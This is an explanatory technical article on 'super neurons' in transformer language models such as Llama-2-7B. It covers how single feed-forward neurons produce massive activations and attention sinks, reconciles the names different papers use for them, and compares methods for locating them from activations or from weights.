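# Super neurons in transformer language models: finding them, testing them, and what they do to activations and attention

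## What a super neuron is, and the parts of a transformer around it

A super neuron is a hidden unit in an early layer of a large language model that has unusually large weights and fires very strongly at the first token of a text. The best-documented example is unit 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. This unit responds to whatever token comes first and stays close to zero at nearly all the others. When it fires, it adds huge values to a few of the 4,096 numbers that represent the first token inside the model, including number 2533. Most later layers barely change those values, and in most of those layers much of the attention goes to the first token, regardless of the token's meaning.

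*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name "super neuron" in May 2026, but the unit itself was already known. At least five papers described unit 7890 or some of its weights between October 2024 and October 2026, each using different terms, so a reader who does not know that they overlap will think they describe five phenomena. Understanding how they overlap requires knowing some of the parts of a transformer.

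### The residual stream, normalisation and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence token in front. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the residual stream, and one coordinate of it is a channel. Every layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step that each block performs as

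$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the stream before block $i$ and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes (an attention block takes in the vectors of earlier tokens as well). Unrolled, this makes the stream at any depth the sum of the original token vector and every block output so far. No block can overwrite anything. A large number that enters in layer 2 is still there in layer 20, unless some block in between adds its negative.

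RMSNorm is the normalisation step that comes before each block. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

with $d$ the number of channels. A learned scale factor for each channel follows, but that factor can be folded into the next weight matrix, so the formula leaves it out. The block works from the normalised copy while the stream keeps its raw size. With 4,096 channels the normalised vector always has length 64, so none of its coordinates can exceed 64. An output in the thousands therefore cannot come from an input in the thousands. The gain has to come from the block's weights and from how the block combines them, which is the reason to look for odd weights at all.

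In an attention block, several heads work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token $t$ meets the key of every token $s$ up to and including $t$, and the head turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

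The restriction to $s \le t$ makes the attention causal, so no token can draw on later ones. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which matters little here.) The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. The weights in each row add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

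### What one hidden neuron reads and writes

The feed-forward layer in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and many other models uses a design called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised vector and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ acts as a soft gate, leaving large positive numbers nearly unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero. For example, SiLU(5) is about 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is about −0.03. In Llama-2-7B, the matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each map the 4,096 channels to a middle layer of 11,008 numbers, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps that layer back to 4,096 channels.

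Each of the 11,008 numbers in the middle belongs to one hidden neuron. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, spell out what a single one does. Let $g_j$ and $u_j$ be row $j$ of the gate and up matrices, and $d_j$ column $j$ of the down matrix. Then neuron $j$ has the activation

$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$$

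and it adds $a_j d_j$ to the stream. The output of the whole layer is the sum of these contributions. (Anyone who checks this against the original should know that Yona and colleagues label the two input matrices the other way round, with "gate" for the one outside the SiLU.)

A hidden neuron reads the stream through two fixed vectors and writes along a third. Only the strength $a_j$ changes from token to token, which scales the pattern the neuron writes and occasionally flips its sign. The neuron cannot write to channel 2533 for one token and switch to channel 12 for the next.

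Li and colleagues measured both readings for neuron 7890 at each position in a text. The first token's vector lines up well with the gate vector, which opens the gate, and has a very large product with the up vector. Later tokens' vectors either line up poorly with the gate vector or have a negligible product with the up vector. On the output side, most of the neuron's 4,096 down weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for channel 2533.

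The super neuron, 7890, is a hidden neuron inside one feed-forward layer, while 2533 is a channel that runs through the whole model and that every block can add to. The two are easy to confuse because the enormous value appears in channel 2533 when one plots the stream, and some papers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network. In Llama-2-7B, 7890 cannot be a channel number because the model has only 4,096 channels. The number 2533 could refer to either, since every layer also has a hidden neuron 2533, which is unrelated to the channel.

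### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave the first full description of the values that such a neuron leaves in the stream. They ran short sentences through Llama-2-7B and looked at the stream in a middle layer, some 40,000 numbers in all. The median magnitude was about 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the fifth was 157 and the hundredth was below 11. They called the four largest values massive activations. Their definition, which they describe as loose, is a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median.

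All four values were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A text with neither a full stop nor a line break has only two such values. Across 100 longer sequences, the two largest values averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, each about 5.5 percent of the mean. That is unusually little variation for values inside a language model, given that every text was different. The values appeared abruptly in the output of the second layer and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

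A massive activation is one number at one token, which makes it different from an "outlier feature", the term Tim Dettmers and colleagues used in 2022 for a channel that carries fairly large values at many tokens. The 2024 paper applied the Dettmers criterion (a magnitude above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 percent of the tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences) and found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B. None of them was a channel with massive activations.

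By 2026 the phenomenon had turned up in enough models for Sun, Canziani and colleagues to list five recurring properties:

1. Massive activations appear only in intermediate layers.
2. They appear in a small number of channels.
3. Those channels spike together.
4. The ratios between the channels stay almost fixed.
5. They appear at a small number of tokens.

The form $a_j d_j$ explains much of this if the spike comes from a single neuron, or from two or three with similar output vectors. Few channels would spike because $d_j has few large entries, and those channels would rise together in fixed proportion because only $a_j$ varies. The spike is restricted to intermediate layers for a different reason. In Llama-2-7B, one early feed-forward layer adds the large values, the middle blocks contribute amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, and a feed-forward layer near the end cancels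 the spike by adding values of matching size and opposite sign. The output weights can't explain why so few tokens are affected, because that depends on the neuron's input.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that this can be an ordinary word instead of a beginning-of-sequence token. Su, Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than 200 studies, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports that the first token often gets the highest attention in 98 percent of the heads of Llama and other widely used models. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it gets a lot of attention while contributing little to the meaning.

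Under one criterion in the survey, a token is an attention sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. But the attention from each position sums to one, so the average total is always one, and no token's total can exceed the number of positions. With a factor of 1,000, a text shorter than 1,000 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink. A less strict measure is the sink score, the average share of attention that a token receives over all heads and positions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this score for the first token, where a value near one means that the token receives nearly all the attention.

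Attention sinks are a pattern in the attention weights, while massive activations are a few values in the residual stream, but they appear together. Li and colleagues followed the first token of Llama-2-7B through the layers and found that the length of its vector and the attention it received rose sharply at the same depth. The usual explanation is that the massive values, once normalised, give the first token a nearly constant key that most queries match. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the two occur together largely because of where modern transformers place their normalisation, and that a change of design can separate them.

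### Earlier sightings

Earlier studies had found parts of this. In 2019, researchers studying BERT, Google's 2018 text-encoding model, noticed that many heads sent most of their attention to the separator token. In 2021, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found coordinates in GPT-2 with values of up to 3,000, large enough to dominate standard measures of similarity between representations. The same year, Olga Kovaleva and colleagues traced outlier dimensions to a few outlier weights whose removal badly damaged the model. Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues, also in 2021, linked activation outliers to the attention on separator tokens.

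Much of the interest was practical. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, has to cover the range from the smallest value to the largest, so one giant value leaves little precision for the rest. Dettmers and colleagues described their outlier features while working on this problem. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to make models handle endless streams of text by keeping only recent tokens in memory. The models performed poorly until the researchers also kept the first few tokens. Also in 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner reported that the first token's vector in GPT-2 grows much faster than the others. The 2024 paper on massive activations connected the large values with the attention pattern but did not identify which weights were responsible.

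### One neuron, five names

Li and colleagues define super neurons as neurons with "exceptionally large" input weights, but they give no cut-off. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, they computed the length of every hidden neuron's gate and up vectors and found that a small group, including neuron 7890, had much longer vectors than the rest. The definition doesn't depend on a neuron's effects, so in principle a neuron could meet it without ever receiving an input that activates it.

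A year earlier, Yona and colleagues had defined "sink neurons" by their effect. These are the hidden neurons that add most to the residual stream at the beginning-of-sequence token and whose removal shrinks the first token's vector. For Llama-2-7B, they list neurons 7890 and 10411. The safest definition of "super neuron" combines the two ideas. It is a hidden neuron in an early feed-forward layer that has unusually large weights and whose output produces massive activations.

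The other three names refer to weights. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, call the gate and up rows of such neurons "massive weights". They pick the neurons by the size of their activation at the beginning-of-sequence token, and in Llama-2-7B their five strongest begin with 7890 and 10411. "Super weight" is narrower. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, use it for one entry of the down matrix, and for Llama-2-7B they give the coordinates [2533, 7890], channel first and neuron second. It is the link from neuron 7890 to channel 2533, nothing more. The neuron has other large output weights, and neuron 10411 does not figure in their list for this model. Mao and colleagues, finally, write of "concentrated columns", the columns of the down matrix that dominate the layer's output when massive activations appear. Their two for Llama-2-7B are 10411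 and 7890. (The "gating channel" in their title is a channel on the input side that sets these neurons off.)

| Name | Source | What it refers to | In Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super neuron | Li and colleagues | a hidden neuron, picked by the length of its gate and up vectors | 7890, given as the example |
| Sink neuron | Yona and colleagues | a hidden neuron, picked by its effect | 7890, 10411 |
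| Massive weights | Oh and colleagues | the neuron's input weights, rows of the gate and up matrices | rows 7890 and 10411 lead the top five |
| Super weight | Yu and colleagues | one output weight, a single entry of the down matrix | [2533, 7890] |
| Concentrated column | Mao and colleagues | all the neuron's output weights, a column of the down matrix | 10411, 7890 |

In Llama-2-7B, a hidden neuron has 12,288 weights. Its massive weights make up 8,192 of these, and its concentrated column contains the other 4,096, including the super weight. These names don't necessarily mean that the weights are large. Oh and colleagues choose massive weights by the resulting activation, regardless of the weights' own size, and Yu and colleagues stress that the super weight is not the largest weight. Only the definition by Li and colleagues requires the weights to be large.

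Li and colleagues use the same mathematics but multiply from the other side, so in their paper the gate and up vectors are columns and the output vector is a row.

The layer also has several names and numbers, all of which refer to the same set of matrices. Mao and colleagues call it the spike FFN, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues call it a step-up block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) calls it the "ME Layer", for the layer in which massive emergence happens. In Llama-2-7B, it is layer 1 when counting from zero, as Li, Yona, Yu, Mao and their colleagues do, and layer 2 when counting from one, as Oh and colleagues and the 2024 paper on massive activations do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which makes it block 4 of 64.

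*Taking Shortcuts for Categorical VQA Using Super Neurons* (Musacchio, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "super neurons" for something unrelated. It studies models that answer questions about images. Its method records single activation values while the model handles up to 3,000 sample questions, turns each value into a yes or a no by checking whether it exceeds a threshold, and keeps the values that answer most accurately. In LLaVA-v1.5-7b, the best single value scored 92.5 percent on questions about whether an object is in the picture, compared with 90.7 percent for the model itself. The method can select values from any layer and judges them only by accuracy, with no condition on weights or attention. In that paper, "first token" means the first token of the model's answer, whereas a super neuron in the sense of Li and colleagues fires at the first token of the input, whatever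 the question is.

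## Finding candidates by running the model once

Finding candidate super neurons in an unfamiliar model takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over a short input, and no training. The searcher finds the layer where the huge values enter the residual stream and ranks the hidden neurons in that layer. Testing whether the model depends on these candidates requires removing them.

Nearly all the information used to find candidates comes from measuring the input and output of the down-projection matrix $W_{\text{down}}$. The input holds the activations $a_j$ of the hidden neurons, and the output is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

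### Choosing the input

The safest input starts with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Oh and colleagues moved this token around in a short text and looked for massive activations in a middle layer of models from five families. Llama-2 and Phi-3 models produced massive activations for whatever token came first. Mistral-7B produced them for the BOS token wherever it appeared, and Llama-3-8B produced them in both cases. A BOS token at the start meets both conditions, and it produced massive activations in all five families.

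Running the model once also takes little compute. The first token can attend only to itself, so later tokens can't change its vector. A lone BOS token therefore gives the same numbers at that position as a BOS token followed by a long text. For the same reason, a hundred prompts that all begin with BOS provide only one distinct measurement of the first token.

Li and colleagues used sequences of random tokens because they were measuring how the first token varies across inputs, and a fixed BOS token would have given exactly zero variance at that position. Mao and colleagues used five sequences, each made of five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary with no BOS, so that the meaning of the text would not influence the result. One of their sequences for Llama-3.2-1B began with the Czech word "stejně", and that word produced a spike, but the four tokens after it did not. Random tokens give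 good evidence that the position matters more than the word, but they fail in a model that requires BOS.

Ordinary text can reveal spikes that don't appear with the other inputs, such as the one at the first full stop in Llama-2-7B. But a spike may occur at any token, so finding it requires taking the largest value over all tokens instead of reading only the first token's value.

A reasonable default is to run the model on a sentence or two of normal prose with a BOS token in front, and then on the same prose without it. Hugging Face's software, which most researchers use to load open models, adds BOS to Llama and Mistral inputs by default, so typing it in as well produces two BOS tokens, and the run without BOS requires turning that setting off.

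### Finding the spike FFN

Mao and colleagues find the layer with two thresholds. For each layer $l$ they average the feed-forward output at the first token over their random sequences. Calling the result $y^{(l)}$, with one entry for each channel $j$, they count the layer as a spike FFN if

$$\max_j |y^{(l)}_j| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_j |y^{(l)}_j| > 10\cdot \operatorname{median}_j |y^{(l)}_j|$$

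The ratio is much looser than in the 2024 definition of a massive activation, which requires about 1,000 times the median. It also applies to what one layer adds, not to the whole residual stream. In practice, whether a layer qualifies depends mostly on the threshold of 100. Massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B reach about 400, so a layer with an output that large would fail the ratio test only if its median were 40 or more.

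However, a fixed cut-off can miss spikes in models whose activations are small. RMSNorm divides out the overall size of the stream, so if every token vector and every block output were ten times smaller, the model would make practically the same predictions, but a spike of 400 would become 40 and fall below the cut-off. Scales do differ this much between models. Oh and colleagues found that massive activations were about ten times as large in Mixtral as in the related Mistral-7B, although the two models otherwise behaved alike. If no layer passes 100, the ratio to the median is the better guide.

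The thresholds also pick up the late feed-forward layer that cancels the spike, which is the second-to-last layer in Llama-2-7B. The spike FFN is the earliest layer to pass the thresholds. Comparing the signs of their outputs is a quick check, because the early and late layers have opposite signs in the same channels.

Sun and colleagues find the layer from a graph instead. They plot the three largest magnitudes in the stream after each block and the three largest in each block's own output. The stream stays large in every layer until the spike is cancelled, so its curve shows that a spike exists but makes the source awkward to locate. The block outputs have narrow peaks only where the spike enters and leaves. The graph also shows when there is more than one source. In Qwen2.5-7B, two consecutive feed-forward layers add massive values, so a search that stops at one will miss some neurons.

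Both methods rely mostly on size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* compares tokens by measuring how much the first token differs from the others in each of the feed-forward layer's three modules. All three differences peak together in only one layer. This comparison needs no cut-off, but it assumes that the spike is at the first token.

Attention blocks also write to the stream, so it helps to confirm that the spike comes from a feed-forward layer before ranking any neurons. Oh and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B by tracking the BOS token through the first three layers. In each layer, they recorded the stream, its normalised copy, the attention output, the stream after attention, the second normalised copy and the feed-forward output. The massive values first appeared in the feed-forward output of the second layer.

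Searching the early layers is usually enough. The spike FFN is in the second of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, the fourth of 80 in Llama-3-70B and the sixth of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. It comes a little later in Qwen3-8B, in the seventh of 36 layers.

### Ranking the neurons

Inside the spike FFN, the simplest ranking is by the size of the activation, $|a_j|$. Oh and colleagues use it on the BOS token and usually keep the top five neurons. Yona and colleagues rank by the size of what each neuron adds to the stream,

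$$\lVert a_j d_j\rVert = |a_j|\,\lVert d_j\rVert$$

where $d_j$ is the neuron's output vector, so a neuron with large output weights moves up the list. Yu and colleagues look for a single weight. They take the neuron with the largest value in the input of the down-projection and the channel with the largest value in its output, and the weight that joins the two is their candidate.

An invented example shows how the rules can give different results. Neuron A has an activation of 100 and an output vector of length 0.5, nearly all of it in one channel. Neuron B has an activation of 40 and an output vector of length 2, spread evenly over 4,096 channels. Ranking by activation puts A first, but ranking by contribution puts B first, with a total of 80 against 50. The search for a single weight finds A, because A adds almost 50 to one channel while B adds only 1.25 to each. A is the right answer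 for anyone looking for the source of a massive activation.

Ranking by activation has a different problem because $a_j$ depends on how the neuron's weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's up vector by ten and dividing its output vector by ten makes $a_j$ ten times larger, but leaves the contribution $a_j d_j$ and the layer's output unchanged. The neuron could then rank higher under Oh and colleagues' rule even though the model does the same thing. This seems like a good reason to prefer Yona and colleagues' rule, as long as one also checks that the contribution is concentrated in a few channels.

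None of these rankings has a natural cutoff, since even a layer with no super neuron has a top five. Oh and colleagues list five neurons for every Gemma-2 model they studied, although the peak in the hidden activations is considerably lower there than in other families. It helps to sort the values and look for a gap, or at least to compare the top few with the median, as Oh and colleagues do in their plots. Yona and colleagues' removal test is another way to choose a cutoff.

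### From two spikes to one weight

Yu and colleagues' rule relies on a piece of arithmetic. Let $X$ be the input of the down-projection, with one row per token, let $Y$ be its output, and let $W$ stand for $W_{\text{down}}$. Then

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

where $i$ is the token, $k$ the hidden neuron and $j$ the channel. Normally thousands of small terms with mixed signs mostly cancel. With made-up but plausible numbers, say activations of 0.05 and weights of 0.02, each term is 0.001 and 11,008 of them with random signs add up to about 0.1.

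Now let one neuron have an activation of 500 and a weight of 1 to channel $j$. Its term is 500 and the rest of the sum hardly matters, so

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

A neuron adds a massive value to a channel only when both its activation and its weight are outliers. With an activation of 500 and an ordinary weight of 0.02, it adds 10, which is noticeable but far from massive. With a weight of 1 and an ordinary activation of 0.05, it adds 0.05, which is too small to stand out among the other terms. When both are large, the input spike identifies the neuron $k$ and the output spike identifies the channel $j$.

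Llama-7B, the 2023 predecessor of Llama-2-7B with the same dimensions, is Yu and colleagues' worked example. They plot the largest magnitude in the input of every layer's down-projection, and one layer stands out, layer 2 counting from zero. The value belongs to hidden neuron 7003. The outputs also have a large spike at layer 2, in channel 3968. In Hugging Face's version of the model, the weight that connects them is

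`layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`

The channel comes first because the matrix has one row for each output channel and one column for each hidden neuron. The caption to Yu and colleagues' plots reverses the coordinates, giving 7003 as the row and 3968 as the column, which cannot be right because the matrix has only 4,096 rows. Their definition of the matrix and their table of coordinates both put the channel first, as does the summary of the work by Apple, where most of the team was based.

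In Llama-7B, swapping the two coordinates causes an error message. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same mistake can go unnoticed. One of its super weights is at [1764, 1710] in layer 1, and because the model has 2,048 channels, [1710, 1764] is also a valid address. The weight there is unrelated, and someone who zeroes it may wrongly conclude that the model has no super weight.

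To get the whole neuron instead of the single weight, take row 7003 of `gate_proj.weight` and of `up_proj.weight`, and column 7003 of `down_proj.weight`.

The approximation is good enough to find the weight but does not account for the whole spike. When Yu and colleagues set this weight to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75 percent. Zeroing the weight removes one term from the sum, $X_{ik}W_{jk}$, so that term accounted for about three quarters of the activation. The rest came from other neurons in the layer or was already in the residual stream.

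A plot of maxima shows only one value per layer, so the biggest spike hides the others. This is one reason why Yu and colleagues don't stop after the first weight. They set it to zero, run the model again, look for the next pair of spikes, and continue until the largest activations have shrunk a great deal (they give no figure for how much). In Llama-13B, neurons 2278 and 6939 in the same layer both write to channel 2231. In Phi-3-mini, neuron 808 in layer 2 and neuron 2723 in layer 4 both write to the same three channels. This gives Phi-3-mini six super weights, the most in any model they examined, while most models had no more than three.

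Rerunning the model after removing the first weight does not change the input plot for that layer, because a hidden neuron's activation does not depend on its down weights. Neuron 7003 stays on top even if the rest of the output spike comes from a different neuron. A more direct method is to fix the spike token and the spike channel and list all 11,008 products $X_{ik}W_{jk}$. They add up exactly to the layer's output in that channel, so the sorted list shows every contributor after a single run. Running the model again is still useful for later layers, because their inputs change once the first spike is smaller.

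### How a search goes wrong

This search is easiest to get wrong on Mistral-7B. Oh and colleagues gave the model a short text that begins with the word "Summer". Without a BOS token, the massive activations were at the first full stop, not at "Summer". With BOS at the start, they were at BOS instead, and with BOS after the full stop, they were at both. A search that omits BOS and checks only the first token will therefore miss the spike FFN in Mistral-7B. When this happens, the first token's activations look ordinary in every layer, but the maximum over all tokens is unusually large in some layers.

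Oh and colleagues point out that this result contradicts the 2024 paper on massive activations, which reported a spike at Mistral's first token. Another appendix of their own paper also lists "Summer" among the tokens that attract large amounts of attention in Mistral-7B. Running the text with and without BOS takes seconds and avoids having to decide which account is right.

Layer numbers cause mistakes that are harder to notice, because the papers count differently. Hugging Face counts layers from zero. Sun and colleagues give feed-forward blocks even numbers, and their block $b$ belongs to layer $b/2 - 1$ counting from zero. Yu and colleagues place the spike FFN of Llama-2-13B in layer 3, Oh and colleagues place it in layer 4, and Sun and colleagues call it block 8. When Hugging Face returns the residual stream at every depth, entry 0 holds the token vectors before any layer has run, so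 the output of `layers[1]` is entry 2.

Using the wrong layer number produces no error, because every layer has a hidden neuron with the same index. Neuron 7890 exists in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B but is a super neuron in only one. Before using a published index, it makes sense to check that the neuron's activation at the first token is far above the median. If it isn't, the neighbouring layers are worth checking.

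A single prompt might give a result peculiar to that prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested this by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and recording which down weights produced the largest spikes in each. (The number of passages is 20 in their introduction, but 1,000 in their methods and results.) They found 58 positions in total. Nine appeared in every passage, and the next most frequent appeared in 63.3 percent. The set stopped changing after about 100 passages.

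One prompt would have been enough to find all nine positions, since they appear every time, but it would also have produced false leads. Four other positions appeared in at least half the passages and eleven more in at least a fifth, so the average passage contained at least four positions that do not always recur. Running a few dozen varied prompts and keeping only the positions that appear in all of them removes most of these. The prompts should start with different tokens, because if they all start with BOS, the first token's activations are the same in every prompt.

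A weight can recur in every passage without being a super weight. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1. Every layer has a largest output, and a weight that tends to produce it will recur even if that output is not massive. Subramanian and colleagues also ran this test only on Wikipedia text, so code or other languages could give a somewhat different set of positions.

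## Finding candidates in the weights, and whether the methods agree

A search of the weights can't go wrong because of a badly chosen prompt, but weights only determine how a neuron would respond to some input, and that input may never occur. Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues each describe such a search, but only the method of Sun and colleagues never requires running the model.

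### Measuring the length of each neuron's vectors

Li and colleagues search the weights using their definition, picking out neurons whose gate and up vectors are unusually long, as measured by $\lVert g_j\rVert$ and $\lVert u_j\rVert$. They then check whether each candidate's down vector $d_j$ is heavy-tailed, with most entries near zero and a few very large ones. A neuron with long input vectors but an evenly spread output would enlarge the whole residual stream a little without producing a spike in any one channel. Neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B passes both checks.

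Neither check requires running the model, but Li and colleagues had to run it to choose the layer. They measured lengths only in the layer just before the jump in the first token's attention. They repeated several of their other experiments on Llama-3-8B but not this one, so the published evidence for the method is limited to one neuron in one layer of one model.

The length of the up vector has the same scaling problem as the activation $a_j$, since doubling the up vector and halving the down vector leaves the layer's output unchanged. The gate vector doesn't have this problem, because SiLU is not linear and no change elsewhere would exactly undo doubling the gate vector. Anyone repeating the measurement should also multiply the weights by RMSNorm's learned scale factors first, since a large weight has little effect on a channel that the normalisation shrinks.

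### Starting from the output channels

Sun and colleagues look for unusual channels first and neurons second. For each output channel $k$ of a feed-forward layer, they combine the weights of all its hidden neurons into one matrix:

$$U_k = \sum_j (d_j)_k\, g_j u_j^{\top}$$

This matrix describes how the layer turns its input into a value for channel $k$, as long as SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 channels, so with one norm per channel in each layer, there are 131,072 norms to compare. The spike channels have far larger norms than the others, but only in the layers that add or cancel the spike. The earliest of those layers is the spike FFN, so the weights alone are enough to identify both the layer and the channels.

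Each $U_k$ has almost 17 million entries, but there is no need to build it. The same norm follows from dot products between neurons, which have to be computed only once per layer:

$$\lVert U_k\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (d_i)_k (d_j)_k\,(g_i\cdot g_j)(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

One can find a channel's neurons by comparing the terms of the sum. Neuron $j$'s term has norm $|(d_j)_k|\,\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert$, the product of the two lengths that Li and colleagues measure and the neuron's output weight for that channel. This product is a better score than either length alone because doubling the up vector and halving the down vector doesn't change it. Sun and colleagues found that in the high-norm channels a few neurons have abnormally large output weights, and that these neurons' gate and up vectors point in almost the same direction. This alignment can also be checked without an input.

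The assumption about SiLU limits the method. A neuron whose gate stays shut adds almost nothing to the output, but $U_k$ counts it in full. Mao and colleagues tested the assumption on first tokens in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama-2-7B.

### Starting from the gating channel

Mao and colleagues start from the input side. They found that one channel of the spike FFN's normalised input, which they call the gating channel, largely determines whether a spike appears. If that channel is $i$ and the spike needs a large positive value there, each neuron gets the score

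$$\alpha_j = \begin{cases}(g_j)_i\,(u_j)_i\,\lVert d_j\rVert & \text{if } (g_j)_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A neuron with a negative gate weight scores zero because a large positive input would close its gate. In models where the spike needs a large negative value, the condition is reversed. The only input weights the score uses are those on channel $i$, whereas a vector's length depends on all its entries.

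This scoring step is the only one that uses only the weights. Before it, the model has to run on random tokens to reveal the spike FFN and the gating channel, the channel where the average inputs of the first and second tokens differ most. After scoring, Mao and colleagues take the three neurons with the largest $|\alpha_j|$ and compare each down vector with the layer's real output at the first token. They keep a neuron only if the absolute cosine similarity is above 0.9.

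Mao and colleagues needed an extra rule for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, because several of the channels with the largest differences already carried massive activations. They checked the top ten in order and chose the first channel without massive activations.

Mao and colleagues calculated the scores for each of Llama-3.2-1B's 2,048 input channels. The gating channel's scores were the most concentrated, with neuron 1417 accounting for 99.98 percent of the sum of their squares. Once the layer was known, scanning the weights for the most concentrated scores would therefore have been enough to find both the channel and the neuron. The scan would probably work less well in a model where several neurons share this role.

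### The neurons each method found

Five groups each used a different rule, and their results overlap heavily. Layer numbers start at zero, and a dash means the group lists no neuron there.

| Model | Layer | Yu and colleagues: spikes around the down-projection | Yona and colleagues: contribution, then removal | Oh and colleagues: five largest activations | Mao and colleagues: $\alpha_j$ and cosine | Li and colleagues: vector lengths |
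|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 7003 | 7003 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 7890 | 7890, 10411 | 7890, 10411, 1192, 8731, 5843 | 10411, 7890 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 7678 | – | 7678, 8811, 11371, 6619, 12281 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | – | 198, 2427 (Instruct version) | 2427, 198, 6412, 12657, 591 | 2427, 198 (DeepSeek distillation) | – |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 7310 | 7310, 8572 (Instruct version) | 7310, 8572, 2514, 1878, 8693 | – | – |
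| Phi-3-mini | 2 | 808 | – | 808, 340, 3644, 2473, 2987 | – | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 | 2723 | – | – | – | – |

For the remaining models, the indices come from a single group:

| Model | Layer | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2278, 6939 | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 12817, 17439 | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-30B | 10 | 14386 | Yu and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1710, 8041 | Yu and colleagues |
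| OLMo-7B | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 (one per layer) | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | 3 | 16581, 3590, 16039, 19670, 13266 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5 | 11891, 30740, 2392, 36238, 12328 | Oh and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 (expert 4) | 7310, 7530, 11981, 7492, 3178 | Oh and colleagues |
| Phi-3-medium | 5 | 181, 7540, 19, 15874, 5137 | Oh and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1257, 2896, 6954, 8624, 7118 | Oh and colleagues |
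| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 2769, 6656, 4889, 14293, 11065 | Oh and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9 | 34659, 32862, 9590, 8959, 32744 | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 1417 | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 5601, 3295, 3750 | Mao and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 11696, 1368 | Mao and colleagues |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 0, 2 | Mao and colleagues |

In every layer that both Oh and colleagues and a second group examined, each neuron the second group lists is first or second in Oh and colleagues' ranking. Each layer has more than 8,000 neurons, so chance can't explain this agreement.

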